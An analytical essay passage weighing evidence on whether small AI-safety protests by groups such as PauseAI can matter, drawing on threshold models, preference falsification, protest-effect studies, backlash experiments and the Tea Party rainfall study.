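The No Kings protests got closer to 3.5 percent of the population than any AI group is likely to for a long time. Chenoweth's team put the turnout on 14 June 2025 at between 2 million and 4.8 million, as Harvard Kennedy School reports, while the organisers said 5 million. The organisers claimed 7 million that October and more than 8 million on 28 March 2026, according to Wikipedia's *March 2026 No Kings protests*.

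| Crowd | People | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, San Francisco, October 2026 | About 24 | 0.000007% |
| PauseAI rally, London, November 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.0014% |
| Nuclear freeze march, New York, 1982 | 1 million | 0.4% |
| No Kings, June 2025 | 2 to 4.8 million | 0.6 to 1.4% |
| No Kings, March 2026 | 8 million (organisers' figure) | 2.3% |
| Climate strike, New Zealand, 2019 | 170,000 | 3.5% |
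| Uprising in Bahrain, 2011–2014 | – | More than 6% |

Chenoweth's 3.5 percent rule is based on peak participation, so turnout at separate protests should not be added together. After the October protest, some supporters told Denver7, a Colorado television station, that the rule already applied because 5 million people in June and 7 million in October made 12 million, but many people will have gone to both. A political scientist interviewed by the station raised a deeper problem, that the evidence comes mostly from authoritarian regimes and the United States was "not quite there yet".

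Whether the rule applies to No Kings therefore depends partly on what kind of government one thinks Trump leads. But it wouldn't apply to a campaign to pause AI even under a dictatorship, because that campaign would be asking the government for a policy, while the campaigns in the data were trying to remove the government.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats the 3.5 percent figure as a measure of public demand. This reading is more modest, and close to the legislator's reasoning about crowds and votes. But a crowd's size reflects public demand only if the crowd grew out of wide support, which is less certain when organisers deliberately aim for a number. Chenoweth warns that no one knows whether the rule will hold once people consciously try to reach the threshold, especially without the years of organising behind earlier crowds.

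### The case for numbers without the rule

The 3.5 percent rule doesn't show whether small protests about AI policy work. Twenty-four people are far below 3.5 percent of a population, but most of the mass movements that succeeded were also far below it, and none of them was asking a democracy to regulate an industry. Activists who tell a picket that it needs only 3.5 percent are misusing the research, as are critics who dismiss the picket for falling short.

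The case for numbers doesn't depend on a strict threshold. Larger campaigns have tended to do better, even below 3.5 percent. Ten thousand people can also do things that two dozen can't, such as run a boycott that a company notices, and they are more likely to include someone close to a minister or an engineer. If influence rises gradually with size, a small protest has a small effect, whereas under a strict threshold it would have none.

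Whether a protest counts as small depends on the politician it targets. Two dozen people are too few to matter to a president, but a British MP with a majority of 200 might well pay attention to two dozen constituents at her office, particularly if she suspects that each of them has friends who agree. Researchers have run experiments to test whether politicians reason this way. The argument about votes applies to companies only through the politicians who might regulate them.

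Even Chenoweth no longer treats size as essential. In recent computer simulations by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking, movements that concentrated on winning over well-chosen supporters of a regime sometimes set off a cascade of defections and won with very few participants. The simulated people defect according to rules the researchers wrote, so the result is a reason to look for such cases among real protests, but not yet evidence that a few dozen people can do the same.

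## The view that a few committed people can be enough

Organisers of AI protests claim that two dozen people can start something that grows, but rarely that so few can win by themselves. Shortly before the international protest of May 2024, Joseph Miller wrote that "the small movement that PauseAI builds now will be the foundation" of a larger one. He argued that judging AI protests by their current size was like judging the impact of AI by that year's language models. AI has improved enormously since then, and London's crowds have grown too. But most things that start small stay small, and Miller's comparison assumed, without showing it, that the protests would be an exception.

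### The organisers' case

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which is separate from Miller's organisation. She thinks protests supplied something missing from the debate about AI safety. Many of the people most worried about AI were writing technical papers, advising officials or working at AI companies. Elmore points out that this can confuse the public, since few people would expect someone to help build a machine that might kill everyone. A person standing outside an AI company's office with a sign is easier to understand. She also thinks turning up shows commitment, because it is so hard to get anyone to do it.

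A group that protests also gives worried people something to join. Da Rui and Fournes argue that concern about AI is widespread but almost entirely unorganised, and that a group can use a crisis only if it already exists when the crisis comes. In one of Miller's hopeful scenarios, an AI disaster short of extinction frightens the country, PauseAI immediately announces a march, and a million people come. In another, every parliamentary constituency has 20 volunteers who email their MP constantly and all turn up to the meeting. Across 650 constituencies, that would take 13,000 people, with each group the size of an ordinary picket.

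PauseAI claims in a guide for organisers that even a one-person protest can have a big impact, especially with some media attention, and that the most important thing is "to just do it". Small protests are also cheap. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's entire spending since 2023, including conferences and training, at under $600,000. That figure leaves out volunteers' unpaid time. Fournes alone worked full-time for two years without pay.

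PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, claims less for protests. He believes that most of the group's results came from volunteers quietly lobbying politicians, and he values protests partly because they bring in volunteers and make the group's name familiar to the politicians those volunteers approach. If he is right, a protest that persuades no passers-by could still be worth holding, provided a few of the protesters later go to see their MP.

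Elmore has gone further, writing that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests." A critic on the forum LessWrong disagreed. He had been involved in protests against SOPA, an American internet copyright bill, and against a new railway station in Stuttgart, and remembered both starting large. Others replied that the Stuttgart protests drew on decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. The critic accepted this but said such groundwork mostly doesn't consist of years of small protests on the same issue.

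The history of AI protests gives the critic some support. Irreplaceable held its walkout in 50 places within three months of launching, thanks to unions and climate groups rather than years of picketing AI labs. A speaker at another protest wrote in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most of the crowd had stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's, and that virtually everyone had come through a personal connection. So small protests are clearly not the only way to build the networks that large protests need.

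When discussing studies that found protests effective, Elmore said she wouldn't have taken it much to heart if they had found little effect, because she trusts her own understanding of social change more. Experienced organisers may well know things that researchers have missed, but Elmore's confidence in her own understanding can't settle the question for people who don't already share it.

### A crowd that is one person short

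The best-known theoretical support for starting small comes from a sociology paper, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which imagines 100 people in a square, any of whom might join a riot. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, and someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 people have joined.

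Suppose 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person with threshold 1 by a second person with threshold 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two people to be rioting first.

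| Thresholds in the crowd | Final number of rioters |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |

The last row extends Granovetter's example. If either of the people with threshold 2 decides to take part whatever happens, everyone joins after all.

The general rule is a short equation. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

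r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when r = F(r). Small differences can matter even when the thresholds are less artificial. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, is 12, the equation gives a final crowd of about four. If it is 13, nearly all 100 join, although the average person is no keener.

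This is encouraging for organisers, because a picket of one doesn't show that everyone else is indifferent, and one more volunteer can occasionally make an enormous difference. When Miller joined Alistair Stewart outside DeepMind in 2023, he was the person with threshold 1. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. He imagines newspapers blaming the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the failed one on a "demented troublemaker", although the two crowds are almost identical.

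The model explains equally well why a protest stays small. Elmore once reported that attendance at PauseAI's San Francisco protests had been roughly constant, at 25 to 40, and the city's two rallies in the autumn of 2026 were no bigger. A large gap in the thresholds could produce this pattern. Everyone willing to join a crowd of 30 may already be there, while the next person would join only a crowd of 100. One more committed volunteer would then draw in nobody else. The organisers would need another 70 people, or a different kind of event, such as the July march.

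Real protests are also less fragile than the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to a single missing person. Someone who usually wants company may turn up alone one day out of curiosity and take that person's place. On the other hand, nobody leaves in Granovetter's simplest model, whereas real picketers go home. His rioters also join partly because arrest becomes less likely as the crowd grows. A legal picket carries little risk of arrest at any size, and people are more likely to stay away out of embarrassment or lack of time, so a bigger crowd does less to remove their reasons for staying away.

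Miller also has a threshold model. In it, the amount of evidence people need before worrying about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and more people pass their threshold as AI improves. These people are responding to AI and would become worried whether or not anyone had protested, whereas in Granovetter's model people respond to each other, so an early protester can set off a later crowd. Miller's model therefore supports having an organisation ready rather than picketing.

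### Worries that people keep to themselves

An early protest might matter more if many people secretly agree with it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this idea to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he had fled. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately expected the Shah to stay in power.

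In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending to believe something they don't. While the opposition looks weak, people who dislike the government keep quiet. If the opposition starts to look stronger, the most discontented switch sides, which makes it look stronger still and brings over people who were less discontented. *Now out of Never*, his later article on Eastern Europe in 1989, argues that by hiding their views, people had misled everyone, including themselves, about how easily their governments could fall.

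People never hid their worry about AI in this way. In August 2023, three months after Stewart and Miller stood outside DeepMind, a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 76 percent of American adults worried about extinction risks from AI and 82 percent wanted to go slowly. Kuran's theory allows for a gap between polls and public behaviour, since he defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. But it also requires a penalty for speaking up, and most people face little or none for criticising AI. One PauseAI volunteer who hands out flyers says the most sceptical initial reactions come from people who think the flyers are in favour of AI.

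The theory fits some professions better than others. Da Rui and Fournes say that volunteers in law and risk management often describe voicing concern as a risk to their reputation. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares them to fund managers, who can survive losing money only if everyone else loses it too. AI company employees and politicians may feel the same pressure. For people under this pressure, who attends a protest could matter more than how many attend, since a nervous lawyer might be reassured by seeing three other lawyers in the crowd. Transformer reported that Fournes told the London march in February, "Look at who's here today," before listing concerns that ranged from safety and labour to art and human dignity.

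A tiny crowd could also keep Kuran's silent sympathisers quiet, because they are waiting for the opposition to look strong. Organisers can't use the theory to decide whether to persevere, because it implies that even after three quiet years, a movement about to grow suddenly may look just like one that is going nowhere.

### Backing many movements for the sake of a few

If nobody can tell in advance which movements will succeed, it may make sense to back many of them. Ozden and Glover (2022) make this argument in *Protest movements*, a report on six months of research by Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest. They accept that most protest movements achieve little, but think it plausible that a small percentage achieve enough to justify funding a portfolio of them. In *How effective are protests*, Ozden compares this to venture capital, where a few very successful companies pay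 for all the failures.

Ozden and Glover draw on several kinds of research to argue that some movements achieve a lot. Natural experiments on four movements found shifts in voting of about 1 to 6 percentage points, and other studies found shifts in public opinion of 2 to 10 percent. British policymakers told the researchers that a few movements had significantly affected policy on climate change and animal welfare, though some thought that most had little impact. Ozden and Glover also estimate that Extinction Rebellion prevented between 0.1 and 71 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for every pound it spent, but they call this their most uncertain finding.

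The studies of voting are less solid than they appear. Ozden defended them by pointing out that all five studies his team had found showed an effect in at least some cases, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. That calculation works only if studies that found no effect were just as likely to be published, and Ozden concedes that they probably weren't. An outside review, *Do protests work*, set aside two of the five, including one about the Ku Klux Klan and Republican voting, because they were not natural experiments.

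Social Change Lab also worked with Apollo Surveys to ask 120 academics what makes movements succeed. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 90 percent rated nonviolent climate protests aimed at government as at least somewhat effective. They thought the most important organisational strength was the ability to mobilise and grow quickly in response to outside events, which is very close to da Rui and Fournes's case for PauseAI. They rated strategic, nonviolent disruption as the most important tactic. But while 69 percent thought disruption was effective for causes with high awareness and support, only 30 percent thought so for well-known causes with little support.

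These are informed opinions about protest in general, and some of the experts were uneasy about generalising at all. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia rated all six intermediate goals "moderately important" because he thinks their value depends entirely on context.

*What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover's follow-up for Social Change Lab, found a large body of evidence that big numbers help, but very little evidence that committed, regular protesters do. This could simply mean that few researchers have studied regular protesters. Still, Social Change Lab makes the best-known case for backing long shots, and it found much better support for the view that numbers decide than for the view that commitment can replace them.

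### How rare is success?

The portfolio argument depends on how many protest movements fail, which Ozden and Glover left to future work. Venture capitalists can look up the equivalent figure for start-ups.

The share of movements that succeed could easily reverse the conclusion. Suppose that backing a movement costs $200,000 and a success is worth $20 million (both numbers are invented). Backing a hundred movements then costs $20 million. If one in 50 succeeds, the expected return is $40 million. If one in 500 does, it is $4 million, which is less than the funder spent.

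The useful comparison is between a small protest and what else the same money and volunteers could do. People who expect AI to kill everyone may argue that preventing this is worth so much that even a minute chance of success justifies the protest. But that reasoning would also justify funding almost any group that claims to reduce the danger, including groups whose plans contradict one another.

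AI protest groups also differ from a diversified investment portfolio. There are only a few of them, and they depend on the same news, so they may well all succeed or fail together. And a protest that puts people off could leave its cause worse off than before, whereas an investor can't lose more than the amount invested.

Famous successes can't be used to estimate how often protests succeed, because people remember them for having succeeded. *Go mobilize* examines why the European protests against genetically modified crops worked and whether the same reasons apply to AI. That is a sensible way to learn how a protest can win, but not how often similar protests lose. A critic of Social Change Lab's report similarly complained that, by focusing on "unusually influential" movements, it had selected them by their results. Ozden replied that his team had not left out any studies for finding negative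 or negligible effects, and that academics mostly study large, influential movements. His reply answers the charge of cherry-picking studies, but the movements in those studies are still unusual.

Ozden added that there are almost no studies of small protests, although most protests are small. His report mainly covers movements with at least 1,000 active participants, so even a reliable success rate for those movements would be too optimistic for a new group with a dozen members, which first has to grow to 1,000. If one in 20 new groups manages that, and one in 20 of those achieves something large, a funder who backs new groups should expect one success in 400. PauseAI has probably reached 1,000 active participants, so its chances are better than those of a group starting today.

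## The view that small protests do little or do harm

Sceptics can argue that a protest of two dozen people is unlikely to shift public opinion when even very large protests may not. More than four million people joined the first Women's March in January 2017, but two economists found that it had no consistent effect on Americans' political attitudes.

If the march changed the minds of 1 percent of American adults, which is a generous assumption, that would be about 2.5 million people, or roughly 0.6 per marcher. At that rate, the two dozen people outside OpenAI in October would have changed 15 minds nationwide. They might have changed more by calling people they know, so a sceptic can share all their fears about AI and still think they should have spent the afternoon on something else.

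### Fourteen waves of protest

*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) covers 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration, climate, race and women's rights. It concludes that protests set off a burst of online activity but usually have very little effect on policy views, votes or the laws that politicians propose and pass.

Gethin and Pons describe their method in an earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (April 2024). They began with a list of nearly every protest in the country, about 110,000 events, and picked out sudden waves of protest on a single topic. The two smallest waves each had fewer than 30,000 recorded participants, which could still be many times the size of PauseAI's largest rally. To measure effects, they used Google searches, about 400,000 tweets, Gallup's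 regular question about the country's most important problems, and several large surveys. One of these, Nationscape, interviewed nearly 500,000 people between July 2019 and January 2021.

Gethin and Pons compared the country just before each wave of protests with the country just after it, a method economists call an event study. Whatever set off the protests may also have changed people's minds, so the researchers repeated the comparison for six waves that organisers had planned months ahead, such as the March for Science and the later Women's Marches.

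They also compared places, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose support for a cap on carbon emissions rises from 50 to 53 percent in counties that had a protest, and from 40 to 42 percent in counties that had none (the numbers are invented). The estimated effect is the extra rise in the protest counties:

(53 − 50) − (42 − 40) = 1 percentage point.

Subtracting the change in the other counties removes the influence of national news, but it also removes any effect the protests had through national news, so this method can detect only local effects.

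The event studies gave these results for the country as a whole:

| Change after a wave began | All waves | Waves planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on the topic | +0.9 standard deviations | +0.6 standard deviations |
| Google searches on the topic | +1.7 standard deviations | +0.7 standard deviations |
| People with any opinion on the issue | +0.7 percentage points | No clear change |
| People giving the liberal answer | +0.8 percentage points | No clear change |

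The burst of online attention lasted about ten days. Gallup's respondents rated the protesters' issue as more important for three or four months, but after waves of protest that were planned in advance, the increase was only a third as large and vanished within a month. Gethin and Pons compared counties and could rule out a change in policy views of more than one percentage point.

The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's death in 2020. Nationally, the share of people giving liberal answers about race rose by four points, and the share intending to vote for Donald Trump fell by two or three. Legislative activity on racial issues also increased.

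Size can't explain why the Floyd protests were the exception, because the Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives against gun violence all drew more people. In 2024 Gethin and Pons pointed to the intense media coverage, and in the revised paper they suggest that protests which break the rules have more impact than orderly ones. Floyd's death itself, rather than the protests, may have changed people's minds. In the April version, views changed only one or two points more in counties with protests, and even that difference disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

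The county comparison is relevant to small protests even though millions of people marched in total. More than half the records gave no crowd size, so in their main analysis Gethin and Pons treated all counties with at least one protest the same, whatever the turnout. On average, these local protests made no measurable difference to local views. But they were part of national waves that people everywhere were already hearing about, and a picket on an unfamiliar subject might do better or worse.

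A margin of one percentage point is also too coarse to measure the effect of a picket, though it is precise enough for a national movement. In a county with 500,000 adults, one point is 5,000 people. A picket that persuaded 500 of them would be an extraordinary success, but the study would not have detected it.

### Protest with and without allies

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, studied protest's effect on government policy rather than on public opinion. He counted the American ecology, antinuclear and peace protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* from 1975 to 1995, and compared each year's count with the next year's changes in environmental budgets, nuclear power and defence spending.

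Protest alone achieved nothing its organisers wanted. The correlation between ecology protests and growth in the federal environmental budget was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Years with many peace protests tended to precede increases in military spending, presumably because President Reagan's arms build-up provoked the protests and then continued.

Giugni also found no sign that the protests shifted public opinion. Politicians made more statements in favour of peace after years with many peace protests, and the arms race became a central issue in the 1984 presidential election, shortly after the large nuclear freeze marches. But he found no effect of such statements on the defence budget. Defence spending is a crude measure of what a campaign to freeze nuclear weapons achieved, but these findings still offer only limited support for the claim in Irreplaceable about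 the 1982 march.

The results improved when protests coincided with supportive politicians and favourable public opinion. Giugni multiplied measures of all three, and the product scored 0.66 against the federal environmental budget, compared with 0.37 for politicians' supportive statements alone. He concluded that movements need both allies and favourable public opinion while they are protesting.

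The evidence for that conclusion is fragile. Giugni had only 16 years of data for this test and no controls, as he acknowledges. He also tested the combined effect without including each factor separately, so the politicians may account for most of the high score. Six of his 25 tests of such combined effects passed his loosest statistical threshold, when two or three would have passed by chance, and one of the six was in the wrong direction.

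If Giugni is right, the autumn of 2026 was a fairly good time to protest about AI, because senators were already warning about it. But he expects protesters to have less influence over foreign policy, where other countries limit what a government can do. A treaty to pause AI is foreign policy, so by his reasoning PauseAI's campaign for a worldwide moratorium had worse prospects than its June 2025 request for prompt safety reports.

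### What averages can miss

An average close to zero can include a large success. If one wave in 14 moves opinion by four points and the other 13 do nothing, the average is less than 0.3 points. Gethin and Pons therefore also examined each wave separately, which is how they found the Black Lives Matter exception. They could hardly do the same for 110,000 individual protests. If a picket persuaded the chair of one congressional committee, that would not appear in their data. Rare successes therefore remain possible, but the data contain no evidence of them.

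Effects may also arrive late. Gethin and Pons cite research finding that the Earth Day protests of 1970 increased long-run support for the environment, but only among people who were school-aged at the time. A study of the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009, described in Quartz's *A Harvard study identified the precise reason protests are an effective way*, found that their political effects grew over time. That study used rainfall as a natural experiment, and rainfall studies generally reach the opposite conclusion from Gethin and Pons. *Do protests work* puts the chance that protests work in certain contexts at 90 percent, largely because of such natural experiments, though its author, a donor to PauseAI US, is unsure how far this generalises.

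The evidence leaves less room for slow effects on opinion than this suggests. Gethin and Pons followed views for up to three years after some of the protest waves they studied, and could still rule out a local shift of more than a point. Effects that appear only when today's schoolchildren grow up would also come too late for people who want a treaty by 2030.

However, AI protesters may not need to change many opinions, since most American adults already wanted to go slowly on AI in 2023. The protesters' difficulty is getting politicians to treat a common worry as urgent. The finding that protests rarely change policy views therefore matters less for protesters than the finding that attention rose sharply and returned to normal within a fortnight.

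Some campaigners bypass public opinion by fighting a particular project. Temper and colleagues (2020) analysed several hundred campaigns against fossil fuel projects, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). Of the pipelines that campaigners opposed, 39 percent were stopped or suspended, or lost key investors. Developers cancelled 26 percent of the opposed fracking projects. The fund pays for climate protests, and these figures don't show how many projects would have failed anyway, since developers also drop pipelines that no longer make financial sense. If the campaigns helped, the lesson applies better to data centres than to research at OpenAI, because a data centre needs land, permits and power, which give its neighbours ways to delay it.

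### Other uses of the time

If 24 people each spend three hours on a protest, including travel, they use 72 hours in total, in which they could have written 72 careful letters to legislators at an hour each.

The letters might not work better. Giugni repeated his tests with a crude measure of lobbying, the money that political committees linked to the movements spent on sympathetic candidates, and again found no effect on policy. Growth in the membership of movement organisations did not predict policy either, but it did predict more supportive statements from politicians for all three movements. If membership growth caused those statements, activists may best spend an afternoon on whatever recruits the most members.

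Most picketers would probably not have spent the afternoon lobbying otherwise. If a volunteer would have stayed at home, her three hours of protesting take almost nothing away from other work for the cause. The objection is stronger for full-time organisers and people with scarce skills, such as an engineer who could be explaining AI to a legislator's staff.

### Do protests put people off?

A protest that turns people against its cause is much worse than one that achieves nothing. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how people react to protests about causes such as animal rights and abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members did things like blocking highways or vandalising property, and in five of the six experiments they also supported the cause less. They saw the actions as immoral, felt less connection to the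 movement and identified with it less, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with 8,001 people in France, had similar results. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax.

Other researchers have found that disruptive protests turn people against the activists but not their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study in which Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain to read about climate protests. Some of the protesters held placards at a peaceful rally, while others blockaded property and spray-painted it. The extreme tactics turned readers against the activists, but the researchers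 found no loss of support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, likewise found that people disliked obstruction but did not significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.

Small samples easily miss small effects, and the French experiment had more than ten times as many participants as Nylund's two studies together. Disruption probably does slightly reduce support for a cause.

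Extreme tactics may also help a milder group with similar aims by making it look more reasonable, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Willer and Feinberg also worked on the six experiments about extreme tactics, and the two sets of findings are compatible because people can think less of the radicals and more of the moderates.

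Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and much more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

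The rise amounts to about 47 people in the sample, and Just Stop Oil may not have caused it. A United Nations climate conference was happening at the same time, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both. A critic of Social Change Lab's surveys, replying to *Protest movements*, argued that biases in how people answer, such as wanting to give an acceptable reply, could explain all of the effects they measured.

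The French experiment found no benefit for moderates. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups, the radical Last Generation and the milder Fridays for Future. When coverage of the radicals increased, commenters became more supportive of the moderates at left-leaning outlets and less supportive at right-leaning ones, but neither change lasted. A radical flank effect may well exist, but it looks small and brief, and it can reduce support for moderates among people who already disliked the movement.

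Just Stop Oil is a particularly useful case for AI protesters because its protests were small. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that despite mostly hostile coverage, the group had not turned the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, and had pushed politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. Social Change Lab also found no loss of support for climate policies in three surveys of about 2,000 people each around the group's protests in 2022. The group's effects on the climate movement and on the repression of protesters are less clear. Five of its activists received prison sentences of four to five years in July 2024.

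### A picket that most people never hear of

Very little of this evidence counts against a peaceful picket. Nylund and colleagues used a peaceful rally with placards as the moderate tactic to compare with the blockade. Gethin and Pons find that protests generally cause no political backlash unless they become violent. A small group still runs some risk, because if one person in a crowd of two dozen throws a bottle, that may be all anyone remembers.

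Participants in protest experiments have to read about the protest, but most people will never hear of a picket outside OpenAI. If 1,000 people notice it and one in 20 turns against the cause, the protesters lose 50 supporters in a country of more than 300 million. It is therefore hard to argue both that nobody notices small protests and that they do serious damage.

A critic could argue that small protests go largely unnoticed and still do harm, if the few people who notice matter far more than everyone else. At an AI company, those people are mostly staff and reporters, and experiments on the general public are a poor guide to how staff react. An engineer who is privately worried about her employer's plans may find it harder to say so once her colleagues associate the worry with a protester in a robot costume.

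Blockades carry more risk, because members of Stop AI who sit in front of a company's doors come close to what Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff mean by an extreme protest, one that people see as highly disruptive or harmful to others. A hunger striker doesn't obviously fit that description, since he disrupts very little and harms mainly himself. In theory Stop AI's blockades could improve people's opinion of PauseAI by making it look moderate, but only among people who have heard of both groups. Many people probably haven't heard of either, whereas about half the British sample already supported Friends of the Earth.

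AI protesters also have a political advantage that they could lose. The 14 protest waves that Gethin and Pons studied were all liberal, but 76 percent of American adults share the AI protesters' worry, so it must be common in both parties. If concern about AI comes to look like a left-wing cause, as one person at the London march in February feared, some conservatives may abandon it. A picket that few people hear about is unlikely to cause this. Fifty rallies on one day, backed by unions and climate groups, are more likely to, so a small protest is safer than a large one in this respect.

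## Rainfall studies of whether turnout changes politics

Gethin and Pons found little sign that American protests change how people vote, but several economists who used weather to study protests found large effects. The best-known study is of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. It held its first big national protest on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry, and concluded that each additional protester brought the Republicans about 12 extra votes in the 2010 congressional elections. If AI protests had a similar effect, a few dozen people could matter a good deal.

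### A wet day in April

Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part in the Tea Party rallies. Madestam and colleagues found rallies in 542 counties, with an average attendance of 815. They used rain as an instrument for attendance because angry conservatives both attend rallies and vote Republican, so comparing big rallies with small ones would have shown little about the rallies' effect on votes.

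They counted a county as rainy if at least 0.1 inches of rain fell that day, which was true of 588 of the 2,758 counties in their data. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but the results held up when they raised it to 0.35 inches.

Rainy parts of the country differ politically from dry ones, so comparing counties where it rained on the day with counties where it didn't could mislead. Madestam and colleagues therefore used weather records from 1980 to 2008 to estimate each county's usual chance of rain in April. They sorted the counties into ten groups by that chance and, in effect, compared counties within the same group. If two counties are equally likely to have rain in mid-April, which one gets it on the 15th is a matter of luck. The researchers also adjusted for region, population, income, race, unemployment and past election results.

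As a check, the researchers tested whether rainfall in April 2009 was correlated with the results of the November 2008 elections. Because the rain came after those elections, a correlation would have meant that the wet and dry counties already differed. They found no correlation.

### From rain to votes

The method uses two equations. The first estimates what rain did to turnout. For each county,

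P = a × R + controls + error,

where P is the percentage of the population that protested, and R is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. The controls are the usual chance of rain and the other characteristics above. The estimate of a was −0.082 percentage points. Since about 0.16 percent of the population protested on average, rain cut turnout by roughly half.

The second equation estimates what turnout did to politics:

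Y = b × P* + controls + error.

Y is an outcome, such as the Republican share of the vote. P* is the turnout the first equation predicts for the county, rather than the actual turnout. Using the prediction removes the differences in turnout caused by local anger and keeps those caused by the weather.

With a single yes-or-no instrument, a division gives the same answer. The Republican vote share in 2010 was 1.55 points lower in rainy counties, so

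b = −1.55 / −0.082 ≈ 18.9

Taken literally, the estimate by Madestam and colleagues implies that an extra 1 percent of the population protesting would add 18.8 points to the Republican vote share. Turnout in a typical county was far below 1 percent, so they describe the result as 1.9 points for every extra 0.1 percent. In a county of 100,000 people, an extra 0.1 percent is 100 more protesters on top of the usual 160.

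The division relies on the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that rain hurt the Republicans only by keeping protesters at home. If rain also hurt them in another way, b comes out too large. Madestam and colleagues name two possibilities. People who stand through a wet rally may go home less motivated, and reporters may be less willing to cover one. In both cases the rallies would still have mattered, because rain would have hurt the Republicans by making the rallies less effective, but each extra protester would have added fewer than 12 votes.

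### Rain on 627 other days

Rain falls in large patches. If the rain on 15 April happened to cover places that were turning away from the Republicans for other reasons, the study would wrongly attribute the whole change to the rain. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) reports simulations in which standard tests found a nonexistent effect in up to 99 percent of cases when the outcome, like rainfall, varied gradually across a map.

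Madestam and colleagues tested whether their result was a fluke of geography by repeating their analysis with the rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. Rain on these placebo dates was just as patchy, but it couldn't have affected attendance at rallies in 2009. If the real result were a fluke, many of the placebo dates should produce a similar one.

Rain almost certainly kept protesters at home, since only 0.4 percent of the placebo dates produced a larger fall in turnout than the real date. The evidence that it cost the Republicans votes is weaker. A larger fall in their vote share appeared on 3.7 percent of the placebo dates, and a change at least as large in either direction appeared on 9.1 percent, or about one April day in eleven. Combining all the outcomes strengthens the case. No placebo date produced as large an average fall as the real one, and 2.9 percent produced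 a larger change in either direction.

### Organisers, donations and votes in Congress

The Tea Party also grew more where the first rallies had stayed dry.

| Outcome | Effect of a dry rally in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers in 2010 | 13% more |
| Attendance at the April 2010 rallies | Roughly doubled |
| Donations to a Tea Party fund in 2010 | 14% more |
| Residents who strongly supported the Tea Party in October 2010 | About 6 percentage points more (average 12%) |
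| House members' conservative voting score in 2010 | 3 to 4 points higher, out of 100 |
| Democratic House members retiring before the 2010 election | 9 percentage points more likely |

Some of these effects are small in absolute terms. Donations to the fund averaged under one cent per resident in 2010, so a 14 percent increase was about a tenth of a cent.

The American Conservative Union calculated the voting score from how often each member of the House took its side in selected roll-call votes. There were 24 such votes in 2010, so a dry rally led to about one extra conservative vote per member. That is a small change compared with the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which was about 85 points. But these were sitting members, which suggests that the rallies could influence Congress even before voters replaced anyone.

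### Information or networks?

Madestam and colleagues doubt that their findings can be explained entirely by politicians learning from the size of a crowd how many constituents care. A representative who knows that it poured in her district should allow for the weather, and treat 400 wet protesters much as she would treat 800 dry ones. If she doesn't, perhaps because newspapers ignored the smaller rally, she should learn of her mistake from polls and letters over time, and the difference in voting scores between wet and dry districts should shrink. But it grew from 2 or 3 points in 2009 to 3 or 4 points in 2010.

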